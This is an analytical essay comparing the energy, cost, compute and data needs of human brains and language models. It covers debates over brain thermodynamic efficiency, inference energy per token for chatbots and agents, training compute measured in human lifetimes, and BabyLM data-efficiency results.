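Eliezer Yudkowsky made the contrary claim in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), in a passage that *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* quotes. He grants that ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes ATP, may be close to 100% efficient, but notes that it has had over 1.5 billion years to evolve. In the brain, he says, every section of a neuron's fibres has to move thousands of ions across its membrane before it can carry another spike. He concludes that the brain's computation is about "half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature".

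Yudkowsky doesn't use this gap to predict how much power AI will need, because he thinks machines and brains use energy too differently for such comparisons to help. In the same dialogue, he gives an example of an absurd forecast, that AGI will arrive once technology can supply a computer with 20 watts.

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell distinguishes two things Yudkowsky could mean. One is that engineers could match the brain using about a millionth of the energy, without making the device much larger or slower. Cannell thinks this is wrong. If the brain performs 10^14 synaptic operations per second on 10 watts, each operation uses 10^-13 joules. A millionth of that is about 0.6 eV, which is less than he thinks one reliable bit requires, let alone a multiplication.

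The other possible meaning is that the brain is far from the limit for a reversible computer, a hypothetical machine that avoids erasing information and recovers most of the energy in its signals. Cannell accepts this but doubts such machines will be practical soon, because they would probably be large and very sensitive to noise.

### The prize for finding mistakes

In April 2023, a reader offered a prize for checking Cannell's work, and Cannell matched it (*$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*). The contest drew more than 100 detailed comments, according to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. The winners were Steven Byrnes, Ege Erdil and the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil and spxtr. The organiser, who judged as a layman, rewarded new technical arguments and did not rule on who was right overall.

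DaemonicSigil had just published *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, which argues that physics doesn't require the extra energy in Cannell's calculation. A device could use 1 eV to hold a bit securely and recover most of that energy when erasing the bit. A digital circuit could in principle multiply two 8-bit numbers using 0.32 eV, the Landauer limit for 16 bits, while Cannell's analog multiplication takes thousands of eV. Moving a bit doesn't require a minimum amount of energy either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

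Cannell answered that he meant only conventional computers, which include brains and all current chips, and agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". With that qualification, his estimate is a forecast about engineering. It can't rule out a machine far more efficient than the brain, though it may still be a good guide to chips over the next decade or two.

Byrnes and spxtr thought the wire calculation was wrong even for conventional electronics. Byrnes considered a wire 100 micrometres long whose voltage rises over a tenth of a nanosecond. The voltage rises along the whole wire at practically the same time, so no segment holds an old bit that its neighbour has to overwrite. The wire erases nothing, so the Landauer limit doesn't apply to it. It still loses some energy, which can be calculated with the ordinary formulas for resistance and capacitance.

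Erdil had suggested looking for a real cable that beats Cannell's limit, and spxtr worked out an example. A signal of 1 watt enters 100 metres of a commercial coaxial cable, 0.094 watts come out, and the cable could carry up to 160 billion bits per second. The heat released is

0.906 W ÷ (1.6 × 10^11 bits/s × 100,000 mm) ≈ 6 × 10^-17 J per bit per mm

or 0.06 femtojoules, more than 100 times below Cannell's lower figure of 10. The example is enough to show that his figure isn't a law of physics. It doesn't show that a wire thin enough for a chip could do as well, and it assumes a receiver that works as well as theory allows.

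In the comments under *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell defends his wire model by pointing out that it predicts practically the same capacitance (the charge a wire holds per volt) as a reader's simple calculation for chip wires, about 1.3 × 10^-10 farads per metre. He thought this could hardly be a coincidence. But the match doesn't support using the model at the brain's low voltages. The energy needed to charge a wire is ½CV², where C is the capacitance and V the voltage. At 1 volt this gives 65 femtojoules per millimetre, close to Cannell's 100, but at 0.1 volts, which is nearer to what neurons use, it gives 0.65 femtojoules per millimetre, compared with his 10.

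Byrnes's distinction between moving a bit and erasing one, which he made about chip wires, also matters for axons. Carrying a spike along an axon doesn't compute anything new. The energy goes into pumping ions, and the Landauer limit doesn't set a minimum for that work, so another way of carrying the signal might need much less energy. David Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation at the Santa Fe Institute, expects axons to be very far from the theoretical limit, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020).

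Each spike makes a synapse release about 10,000 molecules of signalling chemical, which it then has to take back up. Yudkowsky couldn't see how this could be within even three orders of magnitude of the physical limit of efficiency. Cannell replied that a synapse does much more than pass on one bit, because it also stores a weight, multiplies by it and adjusts it. He added that learning needs high precision because it adds up many small, noisy changes.

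The number of particles an operation needs depends heavily on its precision. Each bit fewer cuts the number to a quarter, so at 4.7 bits, the measured precision of synapses, an operation would need about 1,000 particles instead of 100,000. Cannell acknowledges that most synapses are less precise than eight bits but expects the most precise ones to account for most of the energy. Another commenter accepted that precise analog multiplication takes this much energy but thought this was little evidence of how much energy thinking requires. The minimum applies to a machine that copies the brain synapse by synapse, and a program that needs fewer operations could use less.

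Cannell's argument about heat is weaker. One commenter objected that blood cools the brain and radiation hardly matters. By Cannell's own wire model, halving the brain's width would halve its power. Twice as much heat would pass through each square centimetre of surface, but it would have half as far to travel, so the temperature would stay about the same. The commenter wasn't sure this would work in practice. Cannell said he had used radiation only as a starting point and that his conclusion didn't depend much on it. He also assumed a surface of 0.01 square metres, about a fifth of the surface of a sphere with the brain's volume.

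The organiser began the contest very sympathetic to Cannell and ended it much more sceptical. He thought the wire model was probably invalid but still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

### What counts as a bit operation

In *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, Jinxuan Ma and Wanlin Guo put the brain even closer to the limit than Cannell does, at up to 79% of the efficiency that Landauer's principle allows. They start from an estimate that the brain can store 7.5 × 10^18 bytes, thousands of times more than earlier estimates. They get this by counting the repeating patterns of activity that groups of simulated neurons can produce. Their formula has the brain working through all of that memory about 20 times a second, which they convert to 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Each operation uses two 64-bit numbers, and they count all 128 bits as erased:

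6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s × 128 bits × 3 × 10^-21 J per bit ≈ 2.4 W

Ma and Guo compare this minimum with 3 watts, their figure for the part of the brain's power that goes to computing and communicating, and get an efficiency of 79%. Using the full 20 watts would lower it to 12%. The number and size of the operations matter far more. With the middle estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s and 8-bit numbers, the minimum would be about 0.00005 watts, and the efficiency relative to 3 watts would be 0.0016%. Ma and Guo take the 79% figure as support for their model of the brain, but any estimate below 100% would also be within the physical limit, including one thousands of times lower.

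The table shows how much the answer depends on this choice. The first three rows assume 10^14 synaptic operations per second.

| What one operation involves | Least power for the whole brain | How many times more the brain uses, at 20 W |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit | 3 × 10^-7 W | 67 million |
| Digital 8-bit multiplication at the Landauer limit (DaemonicSigil) | 5 × 10^-6 W | 4 million |
| Analog 8-bit multiplication, plus 1 W for wiring (Cannell) | 1.2 W | 17 |
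| Erasing two 64-bit numbers, at 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s (Ma and Guo) | 2.4 W | 8 |

Yudkowsky's factor of half a million would mean that the brain erases about 10^16 bits per second, or 100 bits for each synaptic operation. That count is defensible if the standard is the Landauer limit. Cannell finds a much smaller gap, but he measures it against the energy that conventional devices need. His critics did the most damage to his wiring figure, which makes up most of his total.

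Wolpert is cautious about all such calculations. Landauer's original formula applies to a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, in surroundings at a single temperature. But the brain constantly takes in new information, its bits are correlated over long distances, and it exchanges heat with several sources at once. Wolpert accepts dividing the brain's power by the Landauer limit to get a rough cap on how many bits the brain could erase per second, which is how Carlsmith uses the limit. He thinks a rigorous version would take a large research project.

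He also expects the cap to be far above what the brain does. The physicist Jess Riedel agrees, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), partly because most of the processes that release heat in the brain, such as cell maintenance, have nothing to do with computation. Wolpert helped show that ribosomes, which build proteins, are only about two orders of magnitude above the limit, but he expects neurons to be much less efficient.

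Wolpert is more pessimistic about reversible computers than Cannell's critics are. Anyone who reuses such a machine has to erase its inputs and everything it stored along the way, and he thinks this cancels the energy savings. If he is right, machines can't get below the Landauer limit, but they could still use far less than the 1 eV per bit that Cannell considers practical.

### How much digital chips can still improve

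Wolpert said in 2020 that silicon computers were seven or eight orders of magnitude less efficient than the Landauer limit. Cannell estimates that the GPUs of 2021 were only one or two orders of magnitude from their practical limits. They used a few hundred electrons each time a transistor switched, and he thinks the minimum is one, but the wires between transistors leave less room for improvement than that difference suggests.

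Manufacturers may not be able to use even that much. Working from a 2012 analysis of silicon's limits by Ralph Cavin and colleagues, Cannell estimates that chips could eventually hold 100 times as many transistors as in 2021, but that the energy needed for the same work would fall only about threefold. A GPU with that many transistors would draw an unrealistic 10 kilowatts. Progress since then roughly fits this estimate. From NVIDIA's H100 to its Rubin GPU, peak efficiency with 16-bit numbers rose by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.6, and much of the other improvement came from using shorter numbers.

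Changing the layout of chips could save more energy than improving their transistors, because fetching weights from separate memory uses so much. Cannell therefore expects machines to need brain-like hardware to run on about 10 watts. That conclusion is more secure than his claim about the limits, because it depends on how much energy real chips use to move data rather than on the minimum possible.

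Critics also questioned whether energy limits matter much for AI, since a machine doesn't have to fit inside a skull or run on food. Byrnes considered an AI on silicon chips that performed like a person but used 1,000 times as much power as a brain, or about 20 kilowatts. He said its electricity would still cost much less per hour than his local minimum wage.

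## Comparing the energy and cost of running a person and a language model

The energy a job takes depends on how many operations it needs and how much energy each one uses. Measuring the energy a person and a language model use to do the same work accounts for both.

### Joules per word

In *More than MACs*, Olin-Ammentorp compares people and models at producing language. People talk at a median of about 200 words a minute, so the brain uses

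20 J/s × 60 s ÷ 200 words = 6 J per word

Most people talk at 100 to 300 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses 4 to 12 joules per word. Models work in tokens, and Olin-Ammentorp allows two tokens per word, so a model has to use less than 3 joules per token to use less energy than the brain. He took figures for 12 models from ML.Energy, a public benchmark that ran them on recent NVIDIA data centre GPUs. The models used clearly less energy per word than people do.

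This method counts the brain's whole 20 watts, including the power used for seeing, hearing and regulating the body, but the benchmark measures only the GPUs. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI chips account for 50% to 70% of a data centre's power, so the models' figures should be 1.4 to 2 times as high to cover the whole data centre.

The speed of 200 words a minute affects the result much more. Few people can write a report as fast as they talk. Someone who writes 1,000 words in an eight-hour day uses about 580 joules of brain energy per word, nearly 100 times Olin-Ammentorp's figure of six joules. That figure is reasonable for conversation but far too low for writing that takes thought.

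### Energy per token at small and large batches

The models' low figures depend on batching, which a brain doesn't need. In Olin-Ammentorp's formula for the energy per token, m + k/b, a batch of b requests shares k, the energy for loading the weights, while m stays the same. Measurements by Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, can supply the numbers. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on an NVIDIA H200 GPU. With prompts and answers of 512 tokens each, it used 4.87 joules per token for a single request and about 0.6 for a batch of 16. That makes k about 4.55 and m about 0.32:

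- Batch of 1: 0.32 + 4.55 = 4.87 J per token
- Batch of 16: 0.32 + 4.55 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.60 J per token

The GPU uses 9.7 joules per word with one user and 1.2 with 16, compared with 6 for a talking person's brain. By this formula, a batch of two is enough to bring the GPU below the brain's figure, or a batch of four if the rest of the data centre doubles the energy. The formula was fitted to only these two measurements, so they can't test it.

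Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, tested a more detailed version. It adds the energy for each user's own record of the text so far, which the model reads in full for every new token. Their formula for the energy per token is

E = c + αW/b + βR + Pt

Here W is the size of the weights in gigabytes, R is the gigabytes of record the model reads and writes for each token, t is the time per token across the whole batch, and c is a small constant. For a model with 7 billion parameters on a GH200 GPU, α is 0.12 joules per gigabyte, β is 0.18 and P is 140 watts. Niu and colleagues fitted the formula to three models on two kinds of GPU. In new tests, its predictions were within 3.73% of the average energy they measured.

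A larger batch reduces the energy for the weights and usually the time per token, but it doesn't reduce the energy for the record. Batching therefore saves less when texts are long. Vellaisamy and colleagues found that with a batch of 16, the 8-billion-parameter model's energy rose from 0.55 joules per token for answers of 128 tokens to 2.36 for answers of 8,192. Including the energy used by the rest of the data centre would raise the figure for the longer answers above the brain's 3 joules.

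A model on someone's desk usually takes more energy per token than one in a data centre, as Adolf notes.

### Reasoning models and agents

Many newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and users see little of this text. Chung and colleagues compared two uses of Qwen 3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on one B200 GPU. In ordinary conversation, answers averaged 627 tokens and 95 joules. With reasoning switched on, answers to graduate-level science questions averaged 7,035 tokens and 2,192 joules, 23 times as much energy. These answers were 11 times as long, and each token took about twice as much energy, partly because longer answers take up more GPU memory, which reduced the number the GPU could generate at once from a maximum of 512 to 128.

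The GPU uses 2,192 joules to produce the answer, about as much as a brain uses in 110 seconds. With the rest of the data centre included, the total equals about three to four minutes of the brain's energy use. If the user sees 200 words, the GPU has used 11 joules per visible word, almost twice what a brain uses per word when talking. But a person would also need time to think before speaking, and few people could work out the answer to a graduate-level science question in four minutes. Hidden tokens alone therefore don't make the brain more efficient than the model, as long as the model runs in large batches.

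The brain does use less energy per token than a model that works for one user at a time. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured the energy use of a whole server, including its processors, fans and power supplies. The server had two NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs and ran Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters. The table compares their results with those from the other experiments, using a figure of 3 joules per token for the brain.

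| Model and use | Energy measured | Joules per token | Ratio to a talking brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B, conversation, batch of 512 (Chung and colleagues) | GPU | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Qwen 3 32B, reasoning, batch of 128 (Chung and colleagues) | GPU | 0.31 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, batch of 16 (Vellaisamy and colleagues) | GPU | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one request (Vellaisamy and colleagues) | GPU | 4.9 | 1.6 |
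| Qwen3.8-27B, conversation, about 20 requests at once (Luo and colleagues) | Server | 0.92 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, one maths problem at a time (Luo and colleagues) | Server | 29.8 | 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, one coding agent (Luo and colleagues) | Server | 58.4 | 19 |

The maths problems included 90 from the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. With reasoning on, the model wrote an average of 10,506 tokens per problem and the server used 313 kilojoules. Contestants get three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each. A brain uses 14 kilojoules in 12 minutes, so the server used about 22 times as much. At the busy server's 0.92 joules per token, the same number of tokens would take about 10 kilojoules, or perhaps 20 because long answers force smaller batches. That is roughly the same as the contestant's brain uses, though the comparison does not account for how many problems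 each gets right.

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. Luo and colleagues tested one on 50 real software problems, and the server used an average of 2,989 kilojoules on each. A brain takes 42 hours to use that much. If a programmer needed an hour for the same fix, the brain would use 72 kilojoules and the whole body 360. The server ran only one agent at a time, and the text the agent processed grew with every step. While the agent waited for tests and other programs to finish, the GPUs were almost idle but still drew about 150 watts. Running many agents at once would avoid some of this waste.

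Other estimates also put the energy use of agents far above that of chatbots. Epoch AI estimates that a free chatbot uses around 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy for developing the model, which is what a brain uses in 108 seconds. Lee (2026), in *Advanced AI uses 136.5 times more electricity than standard chatbots, study warns*, reports research from KAIST, a South Korean university, in which agents used up to 136.5 times as much energy per query as conventional chatbots. A short request to an agent can trigger a lot of computation. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* describes eight weeks in which one person's 1,138 prompts to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens, or about 2.8 million tokens per prompt.

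In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) calculated the energy per token from published estimates for an ordinary query and applied it to a log of Claude Code sessions. Hunner (2026) reports the result as about 1,300 watt-hours a day. A brain uses 160 watt-hours in an eight-hour working day, about an eighth as much. However, someone with a coding agent may get more done in a day than a programmer without one, so the energy used for the same work may differ by less than a factor of eight.

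### Thinking per operation

Byrnes compared a brain and a model by computation instead of energy. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he roughly estimated that GPT-3 did ten times as much thinking per FLOP as the brain. He compared 3 × 10^11 FLOP for one forward and backward pass with 3 × 10^12 FLOP for a thought that uses a tenth of the cortex for 0.3 seconds.

Byrnes's figure for GPT-3 is about right for running the trained model, but too low for a comparison with the brain, which learns while it thinks. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and a forward pass, which produces one token, takes about two FLOP per parameter, or 3.5 × 10^11 in total. Running the trained model requires only forward passes. Learning also requires a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as much computation, so the two together take about 10^12 FLOP.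 If the comparison includes learning on both sides, GPT-3's advantage falls from a factor of ten to about three.

Byrnes guessed 0.3 seconds, which is also the time a person takes to say one word at 200 words a minute. Under Olin-Ammentorp's rule of two tokens per word, GPT-3 would need two passes to produce a word. Its advantage would then be a factor of about 1.4 with learning included and 4 without. The share of the cortex matters less, since doubling or halving it changes the answer only by a factor of two.

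The largest uncertainty is the brain's FLOP/s, which Byrnes put at 10^14. With learning included and two tokens per word, the cortex would be about seven times as efficient as GPT-3 at 10^13 FLOP/s, while GPT-3 would be 14 times as efficient as the cortex at 10^15.

The calculation also treats a GPT-3 token as equal to a moment of human thought. If the model needed 100 tokens of reasoning to reach what a person sees in 0.3 seconds, the tenfold advantage Byrnes calculates for it would become a tenfold disadvantage. He acknowledges important differences between people and GPT-3, and thinks people are better mainly at working out how to do unfamiliar tasks. His estimate is reasonable evidence that the brain doesn't need orders of magnitude fewer operations than GPT-3 to produce fluent text, but much weaker evidence about tasks GPT-3 couldn't do, such as scientific research.

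### The cost of electricity and chips

Even when a model uses far more energy than a brain, the electricity can be cheap. For Byrnes's imagined AI, which uses 1,000 times as much power as a brain, it would cost

20 kW × $0.10 per kWh = $2 per hour

His local minimum wage was $14.25 an hour. He had originally used a factor of 10,000, but a reader pointed out that the electricity would then cost more than the wage. Someone else had been quoted about 40 cents per kilowatt-hour to host computers in a data centre. At that price, the 20-kilowatt machine would cost $8 an hour, still less than the minimum wage.

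Luo and colleagues' server drew an average of 1,406 watts while it ran the coding agent, about 70 times the brain's power. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs 14 cents an hour, or about 8 cents for each software problem. The brain is much more efficient in this case, but the saving is too small to make an employer choose a programmer over an agent.

Chips cost more than the electricity to run them. Byrnes noted in 2023 that eight connected A100s, which are older NVIDIA data centre GPUs, rented for less than $10 an hour. Together they draw up to 3.2 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 32 cents an hour, or 64 cents if the rest of the data centre doubles the power use. The higher figure is roughly 6% of a $10 rent.

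Cannell reached a similar conclusion in the comments under *Brain efficiency much more than you wanted to know*. He thought 1,000 GPUs could run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network on about a megawatt. Each copy would use a kilowatt, which is 100 times his figure for a brain but only ten times what a whole body uses. He didn't think the difference mattered much, because a worker costs 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as the equivalent raw energy. That ratio is about right if it counts only the brain's energy, since 20 watts costs a fifth of a cent an hour and an hourly wage of $30 is 15,000 times that.

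Drawing a kilowatt continuously for a year costs $876 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, while Cannell estimated that renting the hardware for each copy would cost between $5,000 and $20,000. He also expected GPU prices to rise sharply if such systems could do people's jobs, at least until factories could meet the demand.

Cannell still thinks energy matters, because even if electricity is a small expense for one machine, the power supply can limit how many machines can run. He put the world's power production at less than 5 terawatts (trillion watts), enough for at most 250 million AIs using 20 kilowatts each, or about 3% of the number of people alive. He accepted that the supply of GPUs was a much tighter limit when he wrote. Power has since become a constraint too. Chung and colleagues write that many data centres can't get as much power as they want, because new power sources take years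 to build. At a site with a fixed power supply, halving the energy per answer doubles the number of answers, which can be worth far more than the saving on the electricity bill.

Cannell's other example is robots, which he thinks lag behind other AI partly because of energy. A robot that carries its own computer also has to carry the energy to run it. An electric car's battery, which holds about 75 kilowatt-hours, could run a 20-kilowatt computer for less than four hours if the car stayed parked, or a 20-watt computer for five months. Some robots could leave the computer in a building and control their bodies by radio, as in scenarios that Byrnes describes, but a robot that has to keep working when the connection fails needs its computer on board.

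## Comparing what it takes to teach a person and to train a model

A robot's computer and a person's brain must both learn before they can do useful work, so it matters whether people also learn with far fewer resources than machines.

### The energy of an upbringing

A billion seconds is almost 32 years, enough time to finish an education and get good at a job. Over that time, a 20-watt brain uses

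20 W × 10^9 s = 2 × 10^10 J ≈ 5.6 megawatt-hours (MWh)

A whole body running at 100 watts for 25 years uses about 22 MWh, though this is slightly too high because small children use less than 100 watts. An average American household uses about 29 kWh a day (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*), so 22 MWh would last it about two years.

The largest training run with a known estimate is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took 246 million hours of work by H100 chips, each drawing up to 700 watts. The other computing hardware multiplies the power by 2.03, and cooling and power losses multiply it by another 1.2. Average power during training is about three-quarters of the peak, which gives

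246 million hours × 0.7 kW × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 310 million kWh

or 310,000 MWh. Much of this rests on vague public statements by xAI, so the true figure could be quite different. The table compares it with one person's upbringing. The last two rows count a person's share of all the energy people use.

| What an upbringing includes | Energy | Upbringings that equal Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
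| The brain, for a billion seconds | 5.6 MWh | 55,000 |
| The whole body, for 25 years | 22 MWh | 14,000 |
| A share of world energy use, for 25 years | 530 MWh | 590 |
| A share of US energy use, for 25 years | 2,000 MWh | 160 |

Even with the widest boundary, training the model took far more energy than raising one person. The blog post *efficiency* concludes that training GPT-4 was about 200,000 times less efficient. It uses an estimate of 50,000 MWh for the training, which is about 2,300 times the body's 22 MWh, and multiplies that ratio by 100 because the brain has perhaps 100 times as many connections as GPT-4 has parameters. The factor of 100 is hard to justify because it treats a network's size as part of what learning achieves, when a smaller network that learned the same skills would be just as useful.

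### Lifetime compute

The brain's lifetime compute is its estimated FLOP/s multiplied by the same billion seconds. For the middle estimate, that is

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP

The full range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP.

Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, counting the forward and backward passes. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took

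6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 7 × 10^23 FLOP

This is close to one human lifetime. The table also includes some larger models. Epoch AI gives a figure for PaLM, a 2022 Google model, and an estimate for Grok 4. The figures for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 come from *Power & grid demand*, a web page that reproduces Epoch AI's list.

| Model | Year | Training FLOP | Human lifetimes, at 10^24 FLOP each |
|---|---|---|---|
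| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 0.3 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 7 × 10^23 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 4 × 10^26 | 400 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 6 × 10^25 | 60 |

The three models nearest to one lifetime could write fluent text and answer many factual questions. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, GPT-3 got about 44% right, PaLM 69% and Llama-3.1-8B 67%. Guessing would get 25%. PaLM could also explain jokes and solve a little over half of a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren. All three models could answer factual questions in more fields than any one person can, but none could reliably do a skilled job unsupervised, as a 32-year-old can.

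Training a recent frontier model takes around 10^26 FLOP, according to Ostrovsky, or about 100 times the computation a human brain does in a lifetime. Such models can do much more than one person can. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), lists a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the translation of 500,000 lines of code into another programming language in under two weeks.

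If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, it gets more general ability out of 10^24 FLOP than developers have managed with the same amount. If it performs 10^17 FLOP/s, its lifetime compute is 10^26 FLOP, about the same as a frontier training run. If it performs 10^13 FLOP/s, training Grok 4 took 50,000 times as much computation as a person uses.

Olin-Ammentorp's *More than MACs* equates the energy a person uses in 25 years with the energy needed to train a model of 10 billion parameters. The comparison depends on how much text the model is trained on. At the efficiency of Grok 4's training, about 4.5 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, the 22 MWh a person uses in 25 years would train a model of that size on about 600 billion tokens. At the same efficiency, training the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on 15 trillion tokens would take about 20 times as much energy.

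### Words read and heard

The difference in data is easier to measure. By age five, children have heard about 50 million words and process the grammar of their language much as adults do, according to studies cited in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). The Transmitter puts the total for a person's first 13 years at around 100 million words. At those rates, a person would encounter 140 to 180 million words by age 18, or more if they read a lot. Even listening to 200 words a minute for 16 hours every day would bring the total to only 1.3 billion.

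Llama-3.1-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At two tokens per word, that is about 7.5 trillion words, over 40,000 times as many as an 18-year-old has encountered. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives a smaller ratio, with language models typically needing three or four orders of magnitude more data than children. That fits GPT-3, which was trained on about 150 billion words. But developers have since trained small models on far more text than the models need to become fluent, because a small model trained on more text costs less to run than a large one of similar ability.

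Some of that text also teaches things no one person learns, such as dozens of languages and the details of thousands of subjects. So the ratio exaggerates how much more text a model needs than a person does to learn any one thing. A better test is to give a model only as much text as a child gets and measure what it learns.

### What models learn from a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, limits how much text a language model can be trained on. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) sets the limit at 100 million words in the main track and 10 million in a smaller one, and adds a track for models trained on English, Dutch and Chinese. A model can be trained on the same text up to ten times.

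A common test is BLiMP, which uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar and checks whether the model assigns the correct one a higher probability. Guessing scores 50%. In the comparison by Bazin and colleagues, the best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual people agree with the answer key a little under 90% of the time, and the majority answer of a group agrees with it 96% of the time.

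The models did much worse on rarer constructions, which linguists find more interesting because children master them from few examples. One model trained on 10 million words got 65% on a test of such constructions, and models trained on up to 100 million words did hardly better than chance at forming questions. Increasing the training text from 10 million to 100 million words mostly improved what the models could already do. Training on conversations with children and training on Wikipedia gave similar results, which suggests to Bazin and colleagues that children and language models learn in different ways.

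A model can also learn good grammar without gaining general ability. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that some entries matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the grammar test BLiMP but scored below people on GLUE, a set of tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The organisers had hoped to test the models on these tasks by giving them instructions, but had to train each model on each task because the ability to pick up a task from its prompt doesn't develop reliably with so little data. Earlier research found that the mechanism behind this ability appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

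Progress in 2026 was slow in the 10-million-word track. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that led the public ranking on 8 September. An autonomous AI research system developed the model, which averaged 42.25 over nine measures, compared with 41.80 for the best entry from another team. The leading entries scored 67 to 73 on BLiMP. They scored 36 to 41 on a test of everyday physical knowledge, where guessing would score 37.5, and 17 to 29 on tracking objects as they move between boxes. Guessing would score 20 on the box test, because Charpentier and colleagues' version offers five possible answers.

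Edman and Fraser (2026, *Qwenfant*) beat their baseline by 11 points in the multilingual track and were in first place when they submitted their model. Part of the gain came from using a large language model to summarise and translate the training text. This weakens the comparison with a child, because the large model had learned from far more text.

BabyLM models train on about as many words as a child encounters, but with far less computation than a child's brain performs. One of the main baselines in 2025 had about 120 million parameters and processed 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeats. This took about 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the brain's lifetime compute. Per word of text, not counting repeats, the model used about 10^10 FLOP and the brain, at the middle estimate, about 10^16. Much of the brain's computation goes into seeing, moving and other tasks besides language, but the brain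 could still extract far more from each sentence than the model does.

So the results don't rule out learning from 100 million words with much more computation. The evidence on whether this would help is mixed. In the 2024 contest, models trained with more passes over the text did better, which is why the organisers introduced a limit of ten passes. In 2025, with the limit in place, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong link between computation and scores in the text-only tracks. But these models were small, and nobody in the contest used anywhere near 10^24 FLOP.

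### Sight, touch and action

Children also learn from much more than words. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, popularised a calculation of how much more in 2024. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, each carrying perhaps 10 bytes a second, and a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours:

2 × 10^6 fibres × 10 bytes/s × 5.8 × 10^7 s ≈ 10^15 bytes

At LeCun's figure of two bytes per token, the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama-3.1-8B come to 3 × 10^13 bytes. The child has received more than 30 times as much data as that, so on this view people don't learn from less data than models do.

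Raw bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn, however, because most of what the eye sees is the same as it was a moment earlier. Children born blind receive nothing through the optic nerves, and they still learn to talk and reason. Olin-Ammentorp cites research finding that people process about ten bits a second when they talk, solve a Rubik's cube or play a video game. At that rate, a billion seconds comes to little more than a gigabyte. This is probably too low an estimate of what people learn from, because it counts only what they use for the task at hand, but it shows how widely reasonable estimates can vary.

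Perhaps the kind of data matters more than the amount. Bazin and colleagues note that parents often accompany their words with gestures or point to things the child can see, which helps the child work out what the words mean. A child can also drop a cup to see what happens. A model learning from text mostly lacks both advantages.

BabyLM has tried to supply some of this, without much success so far. Its track for text and images received a single entry in 2025, which did worse than the organisers' own baselines. The organisers suspect that the ready-made image encoder they supplied limited the models. In another track, a larger model gave feedback as a teacher, but models that only read text generally scored higher. Neither track imitates childhood well. The image models, for example, used still pictures with captions.

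A machine learning a game can have almost unlimited chances to act. AlphaGo Zero trained by playing 5 million games against itself, whereas someone who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000. AlphaGo Zero became stronger than any person, so the extra games had some benefit, but having so many chances to act clearly didn't let it learn from as little experience as people do. Human players also start with years of experience of the world, though it is hard to see how most of that would help with Go.

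### Whether evolution belongs in the bill

Hundreds of millions of years of evolution shaped the newborn brain, and people may need so little data because much of the learning took place over that time. If so, a developer starting from random parameters would have to pay for training to produce what a child inherits.

The size of the genome limits how much information a person can inherit through it. It has about 3.2 billion base pairs, each of which can store two bits, so it holds at most 0.8 gigabytes. Olin-Ammentorp's lower estimate for the information in the brain's synapses is 59 terabytes, about 74,000 times as much. The genome therefore can't contain a list of synapse strengths comparable to a trained model's parameter file. The limit is tighter still because most of the genome probably has nothing to do with the brain. A person's knowledge of a language, a trade or a city has to come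 from experience.

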